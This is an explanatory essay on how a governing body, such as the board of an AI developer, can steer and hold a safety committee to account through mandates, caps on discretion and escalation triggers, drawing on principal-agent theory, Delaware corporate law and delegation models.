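# How a governing body can steer a committee and hold it to account without micromanaging it

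## What a governing body hands over, and what it still answers for

Boards of directors, parliaments, regulators and standards bodies hand some of their decisions to smaller committees. The larger body, the *governing body*, holds the authority and answers for its use. The *committee* gets a share of that authority because its members know more about the matter or have more time for it. The governing body has to steer the committee without redoing its work.

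Suppose the board of a company that develops AI models meets five times a year. Between meetings, a *safety committee* of three directors reads the test results for each new model, questions the engineers, and can stop the release. The committee clears a model in March, and in April the board has forty minutes for its report. The directors can't rerun the tests in that time, which is largely why they need a committee. Yet if the model later helps someone break into a hospital's network, stockholders, regulators and courts will ask the whole board for an explanation.

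The company is invented, but real companies have promised something similar. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to designate an independent board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The committee is to receive reports from an internal oversight team and outside auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Because the accord is not a law, and receiving reports gives a committee less power than being able to stop a release, much still depends on what each board puts in writing for its committee.

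### Why a committee goes off course

Economists call this arrangement a *principal-agent relation*. A principal, who is ultimately in charge, hands a task to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Here the board is the principal and the committee is the agent. Two things make the relation difficult.

One problem is *hidden information*. The committee has seen that the model wrote working attack code in one test out of twenty, while the board has seen only the word "passed". The other is *hidden effort*. The board can't tell from a one-page note of approval whether the members spent three days on the file or twenty minutes.

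A board can always question its committee, but directors need to know what to ask and have some way of checking the answers. The board has a committee because the committee knows more than it does, and that extra knowledge also lets the committee depart from the board's wishes unnoticed. If the board cannot find out what the committee did, it cannot tell which members to thank and which to replace.

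*Drift* is the gap between what the committee does and what the governing body would want if it knew what the committee knows. Suppose the committee holds back a model that the board was keen to sell. If the directors would have done the same after reading the test results, there is no drift, even if the decision annoys them at first. But there is drift if the committee clears a model that the directors would have stopped had they seen the results, even if everyone is pleased. So a board cannot measure drift by its own surprise, though it often has nothing else to go on.

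Some writers use "drift" only for differences in aims and "slack" for lack of effort. But Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a teaching text on American administrative law, uses "agency slack" for an agent going its own way. Using "drift" for both problems suits a board better, because a director looking at a bad decision can seldom tell whether the committee had different aims or made too little effort.

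A governing body can act against drift before or after the committee makes a decision. *Ex ante controls* are set beforehand and include the choice of members, the budget, the procedures and, most importantly, the *mandate*. The mandate is the written statement of the committee's purpose, what it may decide and what it may not do. For example, the board rules that no model is released until an outside team has tested it. *Ex post controls* are applied afterwards and include reports, audits, sanctions and replacement. For example, each December the board picks two of the year's releases at random and has an auditor go through the committee's files.

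A mandate leaves the committee some *discretion*, the set of decisions it may take without asking. The board can keep a decision for itself (a *reserved matter*), such as whether to sell models to armed forces. It can also set an *escalation trigger*, an event or threshold that requires the committee to report or to refer the decision to the board, such as a model exceeding a stated score on a hacking test.

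Open Casebook describes the aim of oversight as enough control to keep the agent from systematically exploiting its freedom, but not so much that the benefits of delegating vanish. The word "systematically" matters because it leaves room for occasional wrong decisions. A board that tries to prevent every one will end up confirming every detail and so delegating nothing.

### Steering looks forward, accountability looks back

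People often use "accountability" for anything good about an institution, such as openness, fairness or efficiency. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens argues that this use is too loose to establish whether a particular official is subject to accountability. He defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

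In the invented company, the committee is the actor and the board is the forum. The definition is useful mostly for what it rules out. A committee that posts its minutes on a website has been transparent, but no particular body has to read them or respond. A committee that sends the board a slide deck each quarter, with no time set aside for questions, has only provided information. A committee that reports only when it chooses to isn't accountable either, because the actor must be under a formal or informal obligation.

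Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens agrees with those who think the possibility of sanctions, even if none are ever imposed, separates being held to account from supplying information non-committally. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can secure redress without being able to punish anybody, and because forums sometimes reward actors. He also counts vetoes, which let a forum block or amend the actor's decisions.

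Accountability in this sense comes after the fact. Control is broader and includes orders, budgets and rules set in advance, none of which requires anyone to explain anything. Steering is the forward-looking part of control. A board can steer a committee without holding it to account, or the reverse. It might write a careful mandate but never read a report, and so never learn what the committee did. Or it might give the committee a mandate of one vague sentence and then judge its decisions severely, by standards the members could not have known when they decided.

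Steering and accountability influence each other. Bovens describes a minister who defends his conduct in the European Council before parliament, which may then amend his mandate. Actors also adjust their conduct beforehand when they expect to be judged. Some parliaments have ministers explain their position *before* they travel to Brussels, and may force a change if the explanation does not convince them. Bovens cites Denmark's as a very active example. This practice resembles accountability but works as steering. Bovens accepts that the line is thin in practice but keeps the two concepts apart for analysis. That seems right, because a board should know whether it is judging a decision or making one.

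The board also answers to others. In Bovens's chain, voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs the opposite way, so everyone in the middle is both principal and agent. A company has a similar chain from stockholders to board to committee. When the stockholders ask about the hospital, the board can say that the committee decided, but it still has to explain the mandate it wrote and the people it chose.

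When several people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He thinks that holding every member answerable for the whole decision is generally hard to square with moral intuitions, though it can suit small collegiate bodies. A committee of three directors fits that description, but a board that later wants to replace one of them will need to know how each one voted.

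### A test for micromanagement

Committees easily complain of micromanagement and boards easily deny it, so a test that both can apply is useful. A board is steering when it changes the committee's mandate, and micromanaging when it leaves the mandate unchanged but decides individual matters that the mandate gives to the committee.

If some directors dislike how the March release went, they could vote that from May onward every model must pass an outside test of its hacking skills. That rule covers models nobody has seen yet, and the committee knows about it in advance and still judges each model. The directors could instead take the file on the next model, read it themselves and vote to hold the model for two weeks. The committee would learn only that one model displeased the board. Its members would probably start bringing every awkward file to the board to be safe, which would restore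 the board's old workload.

A board may question a committee about a past decision in as much detail as it likes without micromanaging, because asking about a case is different from deciding it. Without detailed questions, the board would do a poor job of holding the committee to account. The board also isn't micromanaging when it decides a reserved matter or a case that reached it through an escalation trigger, because the mandate never gave the committee the final say on those.

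The test for micromanagement only means something if the mandate hands over a real decision. A board can cheat by passing a "rule" that fits exactly one model, or by writing a mandate under which the committee needs consent for everything. In the second case, the board can truthfully say that it never steps outside the mandate. Laster (2024), *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, concerned a similar arrangement between a stockholder and a board. The founder of an investment bank held a contract that required the board to get his written consent before eighteen categories of action. Vice Chancellor Laster wrote that with those requirements in place the board "is not really a board". The company argued that the founder held only vetoes, and Laster answered by quoting the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge: "the power to review is the power to decide." This was a trial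 court's opinion about a stockholder and a board, and it is more useful here for its reasoning than as a guide to current Delaware law, but the reasoning applies well enough to a board and its committee.

The board is sometimes right to break the test. Suppose a model already on sale starts helping with break-ins on a Saturday, while two of the three committee members are on a plane, and the chair of the board suspends it. The chair is right to act, even though this decides a single case under an unchanged mandate. The suspension would have been an ordinary use of the mandate if a clause written beforehand had let the chair suspend a model whenever the committee could not meet within six hours, until it could meet. Without such a clause, the board should write one at its next meeting, or it will soon start treating less urgent cases as emergencies.

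Repeated failure is harder to deal with. Suppose the board reviews ten decisions and finds three that it would have made differently had it known the facts. An *override*, in which the board replaces a decision the committee took within its mandate, may well be the right response to the latest of the three. But the run of errors points to a problem with the mandate or the members, which an override doesn't fix. The board would do better to rewrite the mandate, change the membership, or openly take the power back for a fixed period, which is itself a change of mandate.

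The test does not specify how many errors make a pattern. A decent committee that errs in one case out of ten, with each error independent of the others, will still make three or more errors in ten cases about 7 percent of the time. With only a handful of releases a year, a board will often have to act on less evidence than it would like.

### Committees that advise, decide or draft

The test assumes a committee with decisions of its own, and many committees have none.

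An *advisory* committee makes recommendations, and the governing body decides whether to adopt them. The governing body is doing its own job when it rejects a recommendation, and interferes only if it tells the committee what to recommend. A more likely problem is that a busy governing body adopts every recommendation without reading it. The committee then makes the decisions in practice, although its mandate wasn't written for a body that decides.

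A *deciding* committee acts with the governing body's authority, and no further vote follows. This is where micromanagement in the full sense can happen.

A *drafting group* writes a text that another body adopts, amends or rejects, such as a technical standard, a code of practice, or a *safety framework* (an AI developer's published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards). The group has no formal power to decide, but it chooses the definitions and what to leave out. By the time the adopting body sees a finished text, changing one clause may mean changing several others. This gives the adopting body a reason to follow the drafting as it happens, but also tempts it to dictate the wording.

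One committee can mix these powers. For example, section 144 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* covers deals between a company and a stockholder who controls it. For most such deals, one way to shield the directors and the stockholder from a lawsuit is to send the deal to a committee of at least two directors with no interest in it. The board must expressly give the committee authority to negotiate the deal, or oversee its negotiation, and to reject it. The committee's rejection is final, but it may either approve the deal itself or recommend it and leave the decision to the full board. A safety committee that can stop a release but cannot order one has a similar mix of powers.

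### What Delaware law allows a board to hand over

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its statute is a reasonable baseline for boards. Parliaments and regulators work under other rules.

Under section 141(a), the board manages the company's business and affairs, or others manage them under its direction, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) provides otherwise. This allows delegation, but Laster collects a series of statements by the Delaware Supreme Court that the board has the ultimate responsibility for managing the company. The State of Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes the directors' duty as managing the company or overseeing its management, with loyalty and care owed to the corporation and its stockholders.

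Section 141(c) deals with committees. A board may set up a committee of one or more directors. To the extent that the board's resolution or the company's bylaws provide, the committee can exercise all the powers of the board in managing the company. For companies formed since July 1, 1996, and older ones that have opted in, the Delaware Code makes two exceptions:

- A committee may not approve, adopt or recommend to the stockholders any matter that the statute expressly sends to a stockholder vote, apart from the election or removal of directors.
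- A committee may not adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw.

Older companies that have not opted in face a longer list of matters they cannot delegate to committees, including mergers and dissolution. Their committees can declare a dividend or issue stock only with express permission. Even so, a board can delegate almost all of its authority, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*.

The statute does not require a board to submit the release of an AI model to stockholders, so the board may delegate that decision completely. Unless the company's rules or the board's resolution set another number, a majority of the committee is a quorum, and a majority of the members present decides the vote. On a committee of five, three members can therefore meet and two of them can decide with the board's full authority. The committee can also delegate its powers to a subcommittee unless the board or the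 company's founding documents forbid it. A board that wants different rules has to set them in advance.

Only directors can sit on such a committee. A panel of outside scientists can advise the board, but it cannot exercise the board's powers under section 141(c), even if its members know far more about model testing than the directors do. Anything the panel does beyond advising needs a different basis.

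Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on a report that a board committee, officer or employee has presented to the company. If the report comes from an outside expert, the director must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within the expert's competence, and someone must have selected the expert with reasonable care on the company's behalf. The subsection doesn't require a director to repeat the committee's review. But a director who knows that a report is wrong will struggle to claim good faith, and one who never asked for a report has none to rely on. Delaware courts can hold directors liable for failing to monitor.

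## Deciding how much discretion to give

Delaware law lets a board delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, so the board has to decide how much to delegate. More discretion lets the committee use more of what it knows, but also makes it easier for the committee to drift from what the board wants. Economists have a model of this trade-off that is simple enough to solve by hand, and much of the later theory works out what happens when one of its assumptions changes.

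### Holmström's model

Bengt Holmström set out the problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). A governing body has to choose a number, but the right one depends on a fact that only the committee knows, and the committee would prefer a somewhat different number. The governing body can't pay the committee for good decisions. It can only announce in advance which numbers the committee may choose, and then keep to that.

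In the invented company, the number is how many days, from 0 to 100, a new model spends in testing before release. The three directors on the safety committee would take the blame for an accident and gain little from an early launch, so they want ten more days of testing than the whole board would want if it had seen the test results.

The standard worked version, which Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, take as their benchmark, puts everything on a scale from 0 to 1:

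- θ (theta) is the right decision from the board's point of view. It is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the committee sees it.
- d is the decision. The board's loss is (d − θ)², so a miss of twenty days counts four times as much as a miss of ten.
- b is the committee's *bias*, here 0.1. The committee's loss is (d − θ − b)², so its favourite decision is θ + b.

If the board decides alone, its best choice is the midpoint, 50 days. Its average loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or 0.083. The square root of that is 0.29, which corresponds to a typical miss of 29 days. If the committee has full discretion, it always chooses θ + b, which is ten days too high, and the board's loss is b², or 0.010.

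The board can do better still by allowing any decision up to a cap c. When θ + b is below the cap, the committee takes its favourite decision and the board loses b². When θ is above c − b, the committee chooses the cap itself and the board loses (c − θ)². Averaged over all values of θ, the loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when the cap c is 1 − b. With that cap, the loss is b² − 4b³/3 for any bias b up to 1/2. If b = 0.1, the cap is 90 days, the loss is 0.0087, and the typical miss is 9.3 days.

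The best cap is 1 − b because the board would pick that number itself if it knew only that the committee had hit the cap. It would then know that θ lies between 1 − 2b and 1, and the middle of that range is 1 − b. A floor would add nothing, because this committee never goes too low.

The gain from the cap is small here, and setting the cap too low can easily erase it. A cap of 80 days leaves the board exactly as well off as no cap, and a cap of 70 days leaves it worse off, with a loss of 0.015. A board that thinks its committee's bias is small but isn't sure should therefore err towards a looser cap.

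Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991 that no other set of permitted decisions beats this cap. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009), Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues extended the result to rules that involve chance. To discourage long requests, for example, a board might answer them by drawing the number of days at random around a lower average. But Goltsman and colleagues show that the board loses more from the randomness of the results than it gains from the lower average.

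### Asking for advice instead

Many boards would rather keep the decision and ask the committee what it thinks. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this arrangement in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, the committee can say anything without penalty, and the board can ignore what it says.

Suppose the committee says "60 days". A board that knows about the bias subtracts ten. The committee expects this and says "70 days" instead, so the board subtracts more. In the end the board can't believe exact numbers, only vague statements. With b = 0.1, the committee can credibly say only that the right number is below 30 days or that it is above 30. The board responds with 15 days or 65. If the right number is exactly 30, the committee wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to mislead. The board's average loss is 0.031, a typical miss of almost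 18 days.

The table gives the board's average loss for four sizes of bias.

| Bias b | Board decides alone | Board takes advice | Full discretion | Discretion below a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

At b = 0.1, the board loses three times as much by keeping the decision as by giving it to the committee. More elaborate consultation doesn't help much. Goltsman and colleagues show that no non-binding scheme, even one with a neutral mediator and many rounds of talk, can bring the loss below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.030 here.

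At b = 0.4, full discretion is worse for the board than deciding alone, but the cap is still slightly better. The cap is 60 days, and the committee chooses it whenever the right number is above 20, which is four times out of five. The board benefits only in the remaining cases, when a very cautious committee says a short test will do. The board can believe this because the committee leans toward longer tests.

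Dessein (2002) showed more generally, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example, advice is useful only when b is below 0.25, and full discretion beats deciding alone until b reaches about 0.29. So whenever the committee's advice would be useful, the board does better to let the committee decide.

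Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A committee that expects a veto proposes what the board will pass, so its proposal reflects less of what it knows. Boards may reasonably hesitate over this result, because in the model the principal knows exactly how biased the committee is, and a veto partly protects a board that has misjudged that bias.

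Delegating a decision also isn't always better than keeping it and taking advice. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears a junior official's information only through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official passes the information on less precisely, which makes the junior more willing to reveal it. For some range of biases, the minister then does better to keep the decision than to delegate it.

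All the results in favour of delegation depend on the board keeping its word. *Beyond Delegation* (Antić and Iaryczower, 2020) describes Holmström's model and Crawford and Sobel's as opposite extremes, since the principal can commit itself to a rule in the first but not in the second. In the company, when the committee orders 60 days of testing, the directors can work out that the right number was 50, and cutting the test to 50 seems harmless. But once they have done this, the committee will pad or blur its next decision, and the board is back to taking advice. In this model, such micromanagement raises the board's average loss from 0.0087 to 0.031.

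### When a cap is the wrong shape

A cap leaves the committee free to choose within an unbroken range, which Alonso and Matouschek (2008) call interval delegation. Their paper, *Optimal delegation*, works out the best set of permitted decisions for a much wider class of preferences and probabilities, and shows that interval delegation is optimal when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. In *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), the principal faces a series of committees over time, and a simple threshold is again optimal when biases are small.

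Instead of allowing an unbroken range, the board could leave a hole in it by forbidding a few numbers in the middle. Committees that wanted one of those numbers must then go a little lower, which the board likes, or a little higher, which it doesn't. If f is the probability density of θ and f′ is its slope, a small hole hurts the board as long as f + b·f′ is positive. When every θ is equally likely, the slope is zero and holes always hurt. They can help only where the density falls steeply, so that many cases lie just below the hole and few just above it. The smaller the bias, the steeper that fall has to be, which fits Alonso and Matouschek's result.

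Holes matter most when the right answer can take only a few values. Suppose a model needs 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 days of testing, depending on which kind of danger the engineers find, and the board permits only those five lengths. If the right answer is 50, the committee wants 60, but it chooses 50 because 50 is closer to 60 than 75 is. The board gets the right decision every time, whereas a committee with full discretion would always choose ten days too many. Anesi and Seidmann prove that with T equally spaced and equally likely answers, such a menu always produces the right decision if b is at most 1/(2(T − 1)), which is 0.125 for five answers. Their example is a judge who tells jurors not to compromise on manslaughter when the evidence leaves them undecided about murder.

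The best rule also changes when the governing body controls funding. Antić and Iaryczower study a legislature that sets both an agency's policy and the budget for carrying it out, where a policy works better with the right amount of funding. The legislature then does better by offering smaller budgets for policies that lean further towards the agency's own preference than by simply letting the agency choose within limits. A board could copy this by letting the committee order a second outside test and taking part of the cost from the committee's own budget.

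### More discretion for closer allies

According to the *ally principle*, a governing body should appoint committees whose preferences are close to its own, and should give a committee already in place more discretion the closer its preferences are to the governing body's. Both parts hold in Holmström's model. As the committee's bias grows from 0.1 to 0.4, the board's loss rises and the best cap falls from 90 days to 60.

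Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that the appointment version holds if all possible agents are fully informed, but can fail if some are more capable than others. Suppose one committee shares the board's preferences exactly but works out the right answer only half the time, and otherwise picks 50 days. The board's average loss is 0.042. A second committee always knows the right answer but wants 20 days too many. Even if this committee has full discretion, the board's average loss is only 0.040.

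Bendor and Meirowitz also traced many results in this literature to a rarely discussed assumption that the uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent chooses. Under this assumption, a committee that learns one fact knows how every option will turn out. That is a strong assumption for AI models, since a committee that knows what a model does behind a strict filter may still know little about what it does behind a loose one.

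The principle can also fail because a committee is several people who may want different things. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) models an agency in which a subordinate makes the first choice and a boss can change it with some effort. Suppose the board wants 50 days, the committee's staff want 80, and the chair will rewrite the staff's proposal only if it is more than ten days from what the chair wants. A chair who agrees with the board will accept up to 60 days, so the staff propose 60. A chair who wants 40 days will accept at most 50, so the staff propose 50. The board therefore gets exactly what it wants by having a chair who disagrees with it.

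The rule that a less biased committee should get more discretion becomes unreliable when the number of possible answers is limited. In one example from Anesi and Seidmann's model, the right answer is 0, 33, 67 or 100 days, and the committee wants 40 days too many. The board's best menu of options for the committee is 20, 60 and 87 days. If the bias grows to 45 days, the best menu becomes roughly 23, 68 and 89 days. The board still prefers the less biased committee, but neither menu gives more freedom than the other.

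The same example shows that a biased committee's extra knowledge isn't always worth having. Suppose the committee, with the same bias of 40 days, can't tell whether the right answer is 0 or 33. The board can now offer a menu of just 27 and 87 days. When unsure, the committee guesses 17, wants 57, and is willing to take 27. That misses the board's ideal by 27 days if the answer is 0 and by 7 if it is 33, compared with 20 and 27 for a fully informed committee with the longer menu. Given the shorter menu, a fully informed committee would choose 87 days whenever the answer was 33. This is hardly a case for appointing people who know less, because the ignorance has to be of exactly the right kind.

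### More discretion when the facts are uncertain

The *uncertainty principle* holds that delegation is worth more when the governing body knows less about the facts. Suppose a committee wants 40 more days of testing than is right. If the right length is between 0 and 100 days, the best cap on the committee's choice reduces the board's typical miss from 29 days to 27, which hardly justifies having a committee. If the right length could be anything up to 200 days, the best cap is 160 days and reduces the typical miss from 58 days to 34. So a board has more reason to delegate decisions about a new kind of model than about a small update to an old one.

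Anesi and Seidmann show that the principle still holds with a finite number of equally likely answers if uncertainty grows by adding new answers at both ends. But it can fail if the possible answers stay the same and the extreme ones become more likely. Knowing only that a decision is "riskier" is therefore not enough to settle how much discretion to give.

Uncertainty about the committee itself, by contrast, is a reason to give it less discretion. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) models voters who write a constitution without knowing which way their future politicians will lean. The voters should set both a floor and a cap on what politicians may choose. The permitted range widens as the facts become more uncertain and narrows as the politicians' preferences do. The analysis covers only cases where the facts are more uncertain than the preferences.

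If the company's new committee is equally likely to want ten days too many or ten days too few, the best range to allow it is 10 to 90 days. If it could be off by twenty days either way, the best range narrows to 20 to 80 days. A board therefore has a reason to give a new committee a narrow mandate at first and widen it as the board learns how the members decide.

The field evidence on these principles comes mostly from American legislatures. Researchers can't observe an agency's bias directly, so their stand-in is divided government, when different parties control the legislature and the executive. Jo reviews the main studies. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government after the Second World War, as the ally principle predicts. Volden found no such link in state welfare laws between 1935 and 1996. Anesi and Seidmann count Huber and Shipan's study of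 state Medicaid laws as support for the ally principle, while Jo finds its statistics unclear. The evidence for the uncertainty principle is stronger. Anesi and Seidmann cite strong support from Volden, and evidence from Acemoglu and colleagues that firms in riskier environments decentralise more. These studies are weak guides to what a board should do, because a board that has picked its own committee is in a very different position from a legislature facing an agency under the other party's control.

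### When the governing body needs restraining

So far the committee has been the party with the wrong preferences. Sometimes the governing body expects to be that party itself.

Central banking is the classic case. A government wants low inflation, but once workers have signed their wage contracts, it can raise employment for a while with a burst of inflation. Workers and firms expect this and build it into wages, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving monetary policy to a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does, which lowers both expected and actual inflation. Rogoff added that the banker shouldn't care only about inflation, because such a person would do nothing for employment after an oil shock.

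A board of directors can have the same problem. In January, the directors want each model to spend the right number of days in testing, but they know that in November, if a rival has just launched, they will want twenty days fewer. Judged by their January preferences, letting the November board decide leads to a loss of 0.04, even if it has seen every test result. Letting a committee that always wants ten days too many decide leads to a loss of only 0.01. A committee that shared all the board's preferences, including its November impatience, would not protect the board from that impatience.

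Giandomenico Majone distinguished two reasons for delegating in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). In *agency* delegation, the governing body wants expertise or saved time, and the delegate should do what the governing body would have done. In *fiduciary* delegation, the governing body wants others to believe in its long-term commitment, so it gives the power to someone independent, much as a person puts property in trust. A delegate who followed every new instruction could not protect that commitment.

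Much of the usual advice on control reverses when a board delegates to bind itself rather than to gain expertise. A board that wants expertise should choose members who think as it does, and make it easy to change the mandate or the membership when something goes wrong. A board that wants to bind itself should choose members who will stand firm when it wavers, give them terms that outlast the temptation, and make an override slow or difficult, because it isn't bound if it can quickly dismiss the whole committee. In both cases, the committee can still owe the board a full explanation afterwards. But a board that delegated to bind itself should measure drift against what it wanted when it delegated. If it judges by what it wants later, a committee that is doing its job will seem to have gone astray.

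Directors can tell which case applies by imagining that they have the committee's complete file on the day of the decision. If they would trust their own vote, they lack knowledge or time; if they would worry about how they'd vote, they need restraint. Past mistakes also help show which case applies. A board that regrets a release because of a test result it never saw needs a better-informed committee, while a board that regrets one because it waived its own rule to meet a launch date needs a committee it can't easily override. A board is most likely to be tempted when the benefit comes this quarter and the harm comes later or falls on outsiders. The committee's own opinion about which case applies deserves some suspicion, since any committee would like to have a trustee's discretion.

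Self-binding rules also need an exception for real emergencies. Laussel and Long give the example of Germany, which in 2009 added a rule to its constitution that limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, except in emergencies and severe economic crises. A government may have to break such a rule openly in a crisis if there is no exception, but if the exception is too loose, it can claim a crisis whenever it wants to spend more. For the same reason, a board that lets itself override the committee "in exceptional circumstances" should list those circumstances before any of them arise.

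### Free to be stricter, not laxer

A safety committee's job is usually both to provide expertise the board lacks and to restrain the board. One way to combine these roles is *one-sided discretion*, in which a rule sets a minimum and the committee may demand more but not less. If the mandate requires at least 30 days of testing, the committee can order 50 but can't clear a model after 20. The Delaware committee whose rejection of a controlling stockholder's deal is final has a similar one-sided power.

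In Holmström's model, a committee that leans lax should have a minimum. If it wants ten days fewer than the board does, the best rule is to set a ten-day minimum and let the committee choose freely above it. If the committee leans cautious, a minimum that low has no effect, because the committee would never choose less. The useful limit is then a cap on how strict it can be. A board that picks cautious members and lets them be as strict as they like seems to be doing the opposite of what the model recommends.

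Leaving out a cap on strictness may still be right because of the November problem. The board would have to enforce the cap just when it was most impatient, and could easily stretch it into a general power to cut tests short. Leaving it out does little harm if the committee is only mildly cautious. With a bias of ten days, the typical miss rises from 9.3 days to 10. With a bias of 40 days, however, it rises from 27 to 40, and the board would have done better with no committee at all. One-sided discretion therefore works well if members lean a little towards caution, but badly if they would rather never release anything.

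The model's squared loss also gives ten days too many the same penalty as ten days too few. If an early release can do irreversible damage, while a late one loses some sales, the best number of days for the board is higher than the model implies. Some of what looks like bias in a strict committee is then a correct judgment of the board's interests.

If the board can lower the minimum from 30 days to 10 by an ordinary vote, the only remaining restraint is the committee's freedom to be stricter. To protect the minimum, the board could provide that any reduction applies only to models whose testing begins at least six months later.

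If a committee is very cautious, an escalation trigger can partly replace a cap. The committee might hold a model for up to 60 days on its own authority, and after that have to give the board written reasons for the hold. The board could then end the hold only by voting to do so at two meetings at least two weeks apart. Directors could not end a hold in one vote just because it was inconvenient on the day of a rival's launch, but they could still use the second vote to end one they thought mistaken.

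## Writing the mandate

A board can set a 90-day cap on testing in one line, but most of what it wants from its committee is harder to put into words. The members will also have to apply the mandate to models that didn't exist when the board wrote it. If a clause is too vague, they will fill the gaps with their own preferences, which is one way drift starts. A clause that is too detailed decides cases in advance, when the board knows less than the committee will.

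A full mandate has nine parts, and each can go wrong in both directions.

| Part | What vagueness costs | What excess detail costs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Promote responsible AI" fits any decision, so the board can never show that the committee departed from it | A list of today's dangers leaves members unsure whether they may act on a new one |
| Ranked goals | Members choose between safety and speed themselves, perhaps differently each time | Percentage weights for ten goals look exact, but someone still has to score each goal |
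| Powers | Engineers can ignore a "request" to delay a release | A closed list of permitted orders omits the one that a new case needs |
| Prohibitions | "Act responsibly" forbids nothing in particular | Members treat whatever is missing from a long list as allowed |
| Reserved matters | Timid members send up everything "significant", and bold ones send nothing | The board gets its old workload back |
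| Escalation triggers | The committee decides whether the board hears bad news | Directors stop reading alerts that arrive every week |
| Procedure | Two members can clear a model by email in an evening | Members defend a bad decision by showing that they completed every form |
| Reporting | The board receives the word "passed" | The board receives 400 pages, with the worst test on page 310 |
| Review date | Rules written for old models stay in force because nobody proposes a change | Constant reviews let the board reopen the mandate whenever it dislikes a decision |

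Vagueness is most harmful in the clauses on powers, reserved matters and triggers, because people argue about them during a crisis. A Delaware committee has only the powers that the board's resolution or the bylaws give it, so a committee with a mandate to "oversee safety" may have no power to stop anything. The purpose and goals have to cover cases the board didn't foresee, so too much detail is most harmful there.

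### Ends, forbidden means and reasonable readings

John Carver, an American writer on boards, proposed a general answer to how much detail a mandate should contain. The International Policy Governance Association's *Policy Governance Source Document*, which Carver approved, sets out his system in ten principles. The board states its *ends*: the results it wants, for whom, and what they are worth. It leaves the means to the chief executive, who could otherwise blame the board's methods for a poor result, but it lists the means it would find unacceptable even if they worked. Within those limits, the delegate may use any reasonable interpretation of the board's words.

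The system also has a rule for when to stop writing. The board starts with the broadest statement and adds one level of detail at a time until it would accept any reasonable reading of the result. Suppose the directors start with "release no dangerous model". That could reasonably be read as banning a model that can explain how to pick a lock, and they don't want such a ban. They therefore add "that gives an untrained person substantial help in breaking into a computer network". If they would accept any reasonable reading of "substantial", they stop there.

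Afterwards, the board checks only whether the delegate achieved a reasonable interpretation of the policy. According to Govern for Impact's *Should the Board Approve CEO Interpretations in Policy Governance*, the board sends an unreasonable interpretation back with a deadline. If the interpretation is reasonable but not what the board meant, the policy was flawed and the board rewrites it. For example, if a mandate requires a test by "an outside team" and the committee hires a firm in which the company owns shares, the board would add "with no financial interest in the company" for next time. Under the test for micromanagement, this is acceptable because the board changes the rule and lets the committee's choice of firm stand.

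Carver designed the system mainly for boards that delegate to a chief executive, and a safety committee fits into it awkwardly. One of the ten principles forbids giving a committee any job that interferes with, duplicates or obscures the chief executive's. A committee that can stop releases breaks this rule unless the chief executive's mandate excludes that decision. A board that borrows Carver's method therefore has to change the chief executive's mandate as well as the committee's.

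The main criticism of Policy Governance is that ends and means don't separate cleanly. In safety work, the choice of tests largely determines what "safe" means in practice, so a board that leaves methods to its delegate may also be letting the delegate decide the goal. The board also comes to depend on the delegate for nearly everything it knows. It can partly address this by forbidding particular methods, such as relying only on tests run by the team that built the model, but it has to know enough about testing to recognize which methods to forbid.

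Whether the system improves performance is an open question. The source document promises "excellence in governance" to boards that use it precisely, but offers no data. Boards that adopt the system also tend to be willing to spend time on governance, so a simple comparison with other boards would overstate its benefits. Because the International Policy Governance Association insists that the system works only as a whole, a defender can blame any failure on incomplete adoption. The stopping rule and the right to a reasonable reading make sense without that claim, and a board can try them separately.

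Some boards that work this way have written useful prohibitions. Oakland Community College, in Michigan, forbids its chief executive to leave the board unaware of any actual or expected breach of board policy, whatever the reporting schedule. Under the same rule, the chief executive must tell the board if they think it is breaking its own policies. A safety committee could use that clause when a director starts phoning engineers about a launch date.

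### Steering by procedure

A board that can't judge a decision can still influence it by setting the steps that must come before it. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made this argument about American agencies in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). Legislators can't work out the right answer to every technical question, and monitoring an agency afterwards is expensive. Required procedures partly make up for this by shaping decisions in advance. In Open Casebook's words, they "stack the deck" in favour of the groups that Congress means to benefit.

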